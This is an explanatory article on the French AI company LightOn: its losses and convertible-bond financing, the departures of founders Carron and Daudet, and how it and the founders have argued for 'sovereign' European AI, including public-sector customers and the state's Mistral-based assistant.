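LightOn's costs far exceeded its sales in 2025. It spent €6.2 million on employees and €5.8 million on other operating costs, including computing infrastructure, consultants, marketing and the services a listed company has to buy, according to its full results, which the Belgian newspaper L'Avenir carried. Grants from French and European research programmes reduced the loss by €1.1 million, nearly two-thirds as much as customers paid. LightOn also reduced the loss by recording €2.5 million of development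 work on Paradigm as an asset. This is normal accounting for software, and it means the expense is charged against profits in later years, although LightOn had to pay the engineers in 2025.

Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was 29% in 2025, which is low for a software company. In the first half of 2026 it was 28%, up from 15% a year earlier, and ABC Bourse reported that LightOn had cut its outside purchases slightly. But staff and outside purchases together cost €6.3 million in those six months, almost six times revenue, which left LightOn far from the profitability that Carron was still promising in April for the end of 2026.

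### Daudet and Carron leave management

At the listing, LightOn called Carron and Daudet its co-chief executives, although Daudet's formal post was deputy chief executive. He resigned from that post on 26 August 2025. The next day LightOn (2025) announced that he would chair a new Strategic Council of outside experts and remain a director and a significant shareholder.

Daudet said LightOn had to adapt faster to give a clear direction in a field that kept changing. He wanted to return to academic life and focus at LightOn on the upheavals he expected in the medium and long term. Carron said the arrangement would combine long-term vision with good daily management, and he was glad to keep relying on Daudet. LightOn first cut its 2025 target 13 days later, but neither man gave the company's results as a reason for the change.

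Carron then ran the company alone for ten months, until he gave up all his posts on 9 July 2026. LightOn gave no reason, and its announcement quoted his two successors but not him. De Lauzon praised his "decisive contribution" to the company's development in AI. No source attributes his departure to poor sales, though the timing suggests it and the board's stated priorities are consistent with it.

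The board split his job between Baert, the new chief executive, and de Lauzon, the new chair. Baert has spent more than 30 years in business software, mostly in sales and general management, at companies including ExactTarget, Salesforce and GE Digital. De Lauzon had been an independent director since the listing and led the committee that oversees LightOn's accounts and risks. She was previously deputy chief executive of 2CRSi, and before that a senior executive at Voltalia, where she worked on transactions that raised more than €560 million.

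De Lauzon said the priorities were better commercial execution, faster conversion of the technology into recurring revenue, and sustainable growth. Hiring a sales specialist makes sense for those goals. Baert's decision to concentrate on search followed within three months.

The other founders remain on the board. LightOn's *Investors* page lists Daudet, Gigan and Krzakala as directors alongside de Lauzon and Dominique Druon, another independent member, so founders hold three of the five seats. Daudet also sits on both board committees, one for audit and one for appointments and pay.

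All four founders were still large shareholders in April 2026, together holding 2,868,742 of LightOn's 6,432,372 shares, about 45%. They had agreed to keep 95% of their holdings until investors had converted, or LightOn had repaid, 80% of the bonds it issued that month, so Carron is probably still a shareholder. He does not appear to have announced a new post since he left.

### Bonds, cash and the share price

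LightOn's cash fell from €12.1 million at the end of 2024 to €3.9 million a year later, so it needed to raise money. On 13 April 2026, LightOn (2026) announced that a group of investors led by Vester Finance would pay €3.7 million for bonds with a nominal value of up to €4 million.

Three-quarters of them were convertible bonds, which the holder can exchange for new shares. Investors paid €9.20 for each €10 bond. The bonds pay no interest, and after 24 months LightOn must repay the full €10 for each one that has not been converted. The conversion price depends on the market but cannot fall below €5.95 or 93% of the lowest daily average share price over the previous ten trading days, whichever is lower.

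If the lowest daily average is €4, the investor can convert at €3.72 and get 2.69 shares for each bond. At €4 a share, those shares are worth €10.75, a gain of 17% on the €9.20 paid, even if the share price has not risen.

Converting the bonds dilutes existing shareholders, and the dilution grows as the share price drops. LightOn warned that it could be significant. The company calculated that if investors converted all the first bonds at €4.81, the closing price on 9 April, someone who owned 1% of the company would be left with 0.91%. That corresponds to about 624,000 new shares. At a market price of €1.34, the minimum conversion price would be about €1.25, and the same bonds would become 2.4 million shares, more than a third of the number that existed in April. Investors also have a reason to sell quickly to secure their gain, which can push the price down further.

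The remaining quarter consisted of ordinary bonds, for which investors would pay €0.92 million. They had to buy these bonds only once LightOn's shares met conditions on how easily the shares traded. LightOn confirmed the financing total on 23 June.

In April the company said that this money would last until the end of 2027, but that depended on a sharp improvement in the business. LightOn used €8.1 million of cash in 2025. Its cash at the start of 2026 and the full bond money came to €7.6 million, which would run out around the end of 2026 at the 2025 rate.

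On 28 July, LightOn moved its estimate to exactly that date, according to Quartr's *LightOn (ALTAI) Q2 2026 TU earnings summary*. It was in talks with Vester Finance, by then a shareholder, about new financing that could restore the extra year. The shares fell about 23% the next day, to €4.06, according to LV62870 (2026) in *LightOn : perspectives de trésorerie*, on ABC Bourse's investor forum. They had been volatile all summer, jumping 28% in June after news of public-sector contracts.

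According to Euronext's list of company announcements, LightOn renewed the financing on 23 September with the same investors, for up to another €4 million in nominal value, and said this extended its cash horizon. On the April terms, the renewal would raise about €3.7 million. EBITDA for the first half of 2026, with development work counted as a cost, was minus €4.7 million, so the new money would cover less than five months of losses at that rate. To last until the end of 2027, LightOn would need much higher sales, lower costs or more financing.

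The share price kept falling after the renewal. It had peaked at €29 within a year of the listing. On 11 November 2026 it was €1.34, 87% below the listing price, according to ABC Bourse's *Cours de l'action Lighton en bourse*. The shares had lost 43% in a month, although LightOn had released LightOnOCR-3 and LightOn Suite in October and ABC Bourse listed no later news. Sales by investors who had converted their bonds may have contributed. At €1.34 a share, the company's market value of about €10 million implies roughly 7.5 million shares, a million more than in April, which suggests that investors were converting bonds.

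That value was less than LightOn had raised at the listing. If the four founders still held the shares they had in April, their combined stake was worth about €3.8 million, down from almost €30 million at the listing price.

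## What the founders have said about European sovereign AI

Since its listing, LightOn has sold its software as "sovereign" AI. It put the word in the titles of six announcements between February and November 2025, by Euronext's list. The idea is popular in France. On 4 December 2026, five candidates for the presidency debated AI on the television channel BFMTV and all called for sovereign solutions, though they disagreed about taxing AI and about the EU's digital rules, according to Loupia (2026), in *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?*

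### Four meanings of "sovereign"

The most common concern is where the data is stored, and many customers mean only this by sovereignty. A hospital, for example, can keep its files on its own computers or with a host in France.

Control of the model is a separate matter. If the hospital uses a model on a supplier's machines, the supplier can change the model, withdraw it or raise its price. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model keeps its copy whatever the developer does next.

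A supplier's country matters because its government can give the supplier orders. In June 2026, non-Americans lost access to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. A member of the French government told the Assemblée nationale that even Anthropic's foreign employees could no longer use it, and argued that Europe should avoid both a lack of regulation and disorderly regulation.

Emmanuel Leroux, who runs the French computer maker Bull, set the strictest standard at a 2026 event held by the French cloud provider OUTSCALE. He argued that sovereignty requires control over components, firmware (the software built into hardware) and software platforms, according to OUTSCALE's *How can Europe ensure the deployment of sovereign and trustworthy AI?* Very little European AI would meet that standard, since most of it runs on American GPUs.

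A customer can have one kind of control without the others. For example, a French bank that rents an American model can control where its files are stored by keeping them in Paris, but it could lose access to the model overnight. The French state set out its own definition in a Prime Minister's circular of 5 February 2026. An official from DINUM, the state's digital directorate, told an Assemblée nationale hearing that the state's control over its own computer systems was increasingly a condition of sovereignty.

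### Carron's and Daudet's statements, 2022 to 2026

Carron's early comments focused on language. On 12 April 2022 LightOn launched Muse, a service that gave software developers access to models trained directly in French, English, German, Spanish and Italian. Developers otherwise usually combined an English model with paid translation. In the announcement from LightOn (2022), Carron called native training essential because "every language reflects some cultural elements of the people who speak it". He also saw large growth potential in native training, but did not mention sovereignty.

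In November 2022, Daudet called for a truly sovereign European cloud and a "Buy European Act", the usual name for a law that would favour European suppliers in public purchasing. His article, *Cloud souverain* (Daudet, 2022), was a reply to Thomas Reynaud, who had warned about Europe's dependence on foreign cloud companies in the same online journal, published by the think tank Terra Nova. Daudet agreed, but added that a European cloud would be of little use for AI without the right processors.

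No European provider then offered Nvidia's most powerful cards, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft had offered them for two years. LightOn therefore ran its customers' models on an American cloud, as Daudet admitted. He also gave the example of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights. The French state had paid for its training on the Jean Zay supercomputer, at a cost equivalent to several million euros, but BLOOM was too big for French clouds to run. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 352 gigabytes, which is too much for four of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte cards.

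Daudet wanted European clouds to buy the expensive hardware and expected growing demand to cover the cost. He accepted dependence on American chips to escape American clouds. LightOn would have benefited, but the article described the company's position much more candidly than its marketing has since.

In a post on 10 December 2024, two weeks after its listing, LightOn described itself as well placed to make "AI sovereignty a reality in Europe and elsewhere". Neither founder signed the post, so it is company marketing.

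On 3 February 2025 LightOn joined OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 companies, universities and computing centres that is developing open multilingual models with support from the European Commission. The partners included Germany's Aleph Alpha and a Finnish subsidiary of the American chip company AMD, but not Mistral. In LightOn's announcement (2025), Daudet called the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, "a true catalyst for innovation towards trustworthy AI", but did not explain how it would have that effect. He also argued that cheaper models could meet professional needs, so Europe did not have to join a "frantic race for power".

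Carron's short statements in 2025 mostly accompanied customer announcements. On 19 June, LightOn (2025) announced that Sodern, a subsidiary of the rocket maker ArianeGroup, had adopted Paradigm, and Carron presented this as proof that sovereignty, security and powerful AI could go together. In an undated LightOn announcement about Afnic, which manages France's .fr internet addresses, he stressed that critical data would stay in France. These are sales statements, mainly about where data is stored.

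His longest argument, *How Europe is shaping the contours of next-generation industrial AI* (Carron, 2025), appeared in the newspaper *La Tribune*, and LightOn reposted it on 8 September 2025. Carron wrote that manufacturers such as Safran and Thales hold confidential data they cannot send to a public cloud. The large models of the day ran on non-European clouds under foreign law and had no access to a manufacturer's own records. He proposed running specialised AI on local servers and using RAG to give it access to decades of technical reports, which would turn Europe's industrial archives into an advantage over better-funded American and Chinese competitors. He also welcomed the EU's €20 billion plan for "AI gigafactories" and listed "appropriate regulation" among Europe's assets, without naming the AI Act.

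Carron signed the article as chief executive and recommended a product very similar to Paradigm. The argument for running AI near confidential data is sound, but it is a weaker argument for buying from a European company, because a manufacturer can run an open model from any country on its own servers.

Daudet had left LightOn's management by the time he gave his next substantial interview, which the think tank Renaissance Numérique published on 26 February 2026. Renaissance Numérique introduced him as executive director of normalesup.ai and co-founder of LightOn. He told Reltgen (2026), in *Generative AI in 2025*, that models with 40 to 50 billion weights were enough for most targeted business uses. A model with 45 billion weights takes up about 90 gigabytes, roughly a quarter of what BLOOM needs, so many more organisations could run it themselves.

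Daudet added that developers can obtain such models by distilling larger ones, and he expected the largest models to keep improving. If he is right, European customers do not need to run giant models, but Europe will still depend on whoever trains them unless projects such as OpenEuroLLM can supply good enough substitutes.

At the 2026 OUTSCALE event, according to OUTSCALE's paraphrase, Carron favoured ordinary processors over costly infrastructure when they met a customer's needs, and document retrieval over the raw power of a large model. On 15 June 2026, less than a month before he resigned, he said in a LightOn announcement that sovereign AI had become "the engine of the modernisation of our State" (in French). Baert does not appear to have made the sovereignty argument publicly in his own name since taking over in July.

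Carron directed his remarks on competition mainly at the American technology companies. Neither founder named Mistral in any of these statements. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave evidence to a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence on 12 May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026), but neither Carron nor Daudet appears to have done so.

### Daudet on the risks of AI

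Daudet has spoken about AI's dangers mainly in connection with *Dream Machine*, a graphic novel he wrote with the artist Appupen. Its hero, a computer scientist, goes to work for a shady corporation called REAL, and the story also explains how language models work. Publishers Weekly called the book "muddled" in its review.

In March 2024, Daudet told Dasgupta in *The threat of AI-driven job loss and corporate takeover of the world* that sentient AI was a fantasy. He thought large technology companies were spreading the idea to distract people from job losses and copyright, but admitted that the field was moving too fast for confident predictions. In another interview about the book, Kunzum Review's *AI Is Going To Affect Everybody*, he said that he did not know what "super-intelligent" AI meant and that AI running a whole company or country was science fiction. He worried about lost jobs,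 lost privacy and people trusting systems that have "no notion of truth".

An AI system can do harm even if it is not sentient. In the interview published in February 2026, Daudet discussed Anthropic's report of an espionage campaign that used its model Claude, and said that AI now let small teams of hackers work on a previously unthinkable scale. He added that researchers could not fully explain how models come to act as agents, because the science was lagging behind the engineering. Carron does not appear to have commented publicly on AI risk beyond the security of customers' data.

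### American chips, Gulf money and foreign models

LightOn's products give customers different degrees of control depending on how they install them and which model they choose.

| Arrangement | Where the documents sit | Who controls the model | Whose law applies | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightOn's models in 2022 | On an American cloud | LightOn | French for LightOn, American for the cloud | Nvidia's |
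| Paradigm on a customer's own computers, with an open model | With the customer | The customer | French for LightOn | Mainly Nvidia's |
| LightOn Suite on Scaleway, with a model from Anthropic or OpenAI | On a French cloud, but selected passages go to the model | Anthropic or OpenAI | French for LightOn, American for the model's supplier | Mainly American |

None of these arrangements avoids American chips. The founders' own processor could not replace them, because it could not run a trained language model. Daudet's answer in 2022 was to buy Nvidia's cards and put them in European data centres, while Carron's was to use fewer of them. Carron's approach saves money and reduces the effect of a shortage, but most ordinary server processors are American designs too. LightOn said in December 2025 that a lack of GPUs had delayed customers' projects. If that is right, the dependence has already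 hurt the company. If Washington restricts exports, customers can keep using the cards they own but may be unable to buy more.

The partnership with Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American server maker, is easier to defend. The two companies developed a joint offer for businesses, according to ActuIA's *Igor Carron*, and LightOn promoted the partnership in the same December 2024 post where it promised AI sovereignty. LightOn does not appear to have answered this objection directly. But a company that only sells a server does not normally hold the data on it, so the arrangement is compatible with keeping documents in France. It fails only Leroux's test, which also covers the hardware and firmware.

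LightOn's work on Falcon raises a different question about sovereignty, since it helped Abu Dhabi build its own AI. LightOn also offered Alfred-40B, its tuned version of Falcon, to businesses and public services. The model had Emirati origins, but its open weights let them run it without Abu Dhabi's help. LightOn's closest answer is its promise to bring sovereignty to Europe "and elsewhere". No Gulf customer for Paradigm appears to be public, but LightOn complained in July 2026 that tension in the Middle East was affecting sales, which suggests it was looking for customers there.

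The foreign models in LightOn Suite are harder to reconcile with what the company told public bodies. In June 2026 LightOn promised them open models, a system they could audit and independence from large non-European cloud companies. Four months later it launched a product that can use closed American models. LightOn's promise not to tie customers to one supplier is a partial defence, because customers choose the model and can change it later. But a customer who chooses Anthropic or OpenAI gives up control of the model and is exposed to the kind of decision that cut off Mythos.

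### Public customers and the state's own assistant

On 15 June 2026 LightOn announced that about fifteen French public institutions, including ministries, regions and local authorities, were using its software in their daily work. It named only two of them in the announcement, according to ABC Bourse's *LightOn déploie son IA souveraine dans une quinzaine d'institutions publiques* (2026).

Infocom'94 runs shared computer services for 26 local public bodies in Val-de-Marne, south-east of Paris. In May it signed a three-year contract to automate simpler computer-support requests, with the data kept on-premises. The Île-de-France Regional Council used LightOn's software to build "Tech Assistant", which answers questions from its internal documentation. The council hopes to cut its monthly computer-support requests by 30%, but LightOn gave no results.

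The shares rose 28% the next day. BFM Bourse's *Après les annonces de Lecornu sur l'intelligence artificielle* linked the rise to these contracts and to Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu's announcements that morning. Neither justified much optimism about LightOn's sales. Its annual recurring revenue from all customers was €1.9 million at the end of June, so the fifteen institutions must have paid an average of less than €127,000 a year each.

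Lecornu promised another €655 million for AI and a conversational assistant for one million public employees, according to franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026). The same day, the minister David Amiel told Imperatrice (2026), in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*, that the state was barring its staff from tools such as ChatGPT and giving them a French model. The ban's legal force is less clear. DINUM's *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026), issued that month as the common reference for state employees, has no regulatory force in itself, so a binding ban would need another basis.

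Mistral's models power the French state's chatbot, the Assistant, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools*, although The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* reported that the government had not specified a supplier. An agreement published by the economy ministry supports the Mistral report. In it, DINUM (2025) described a partnership to test Mistral's proprietary models until June 2026 on dedicated secure infrastructure provided with Outscale. The trial covered 10,000 licences from December 2025, according to DITP's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026).

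The Assistant is not "sovereign" in every sense either. Mistral is French, but the models in the trial were proprietary, so the state does not control them as it would an open model on its own machines. In a written question published by the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament complained that Mistral's main investors were not European and that the government had not disclosed where it would host the full service.

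The price is the most discouraging part for a smaller supplier. Modern Ghana put the cost of installing the Assistant at about €700,000, or 70 cents for each of the million users. LightOn would earn roughly that much in a year from a dozen contracts of the size it signed in the summer of 2025. LightOn has little chance of selling general-purpose assistants to ministries that can get one this cheaply.

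Searching an institution's own confidential files is a more promising market, and Baert chose it in September. But LightOn could lose part of that market too. *AI and the public administration* (2026), a report by the government inspectorate IGAS, recommends shared AI tools for support functions, and both of LightOn's named public customers use its software for IT support. The report also found that public spending on AI was small and scattered. DINUM, government departments and the employment agency France Travail together committed €53.6 million to AI between 2023 and 2025.

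LightOn may have more time in local government. The Assistant's first million users will come from 2.6 million civil servants, apparently the state's own staff, whereas Infocom'94 and the regional council are local bodies. But Mistral also wants to reach local bodies. Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026) gives the eventual goal as all 5.7 million public servants in France.
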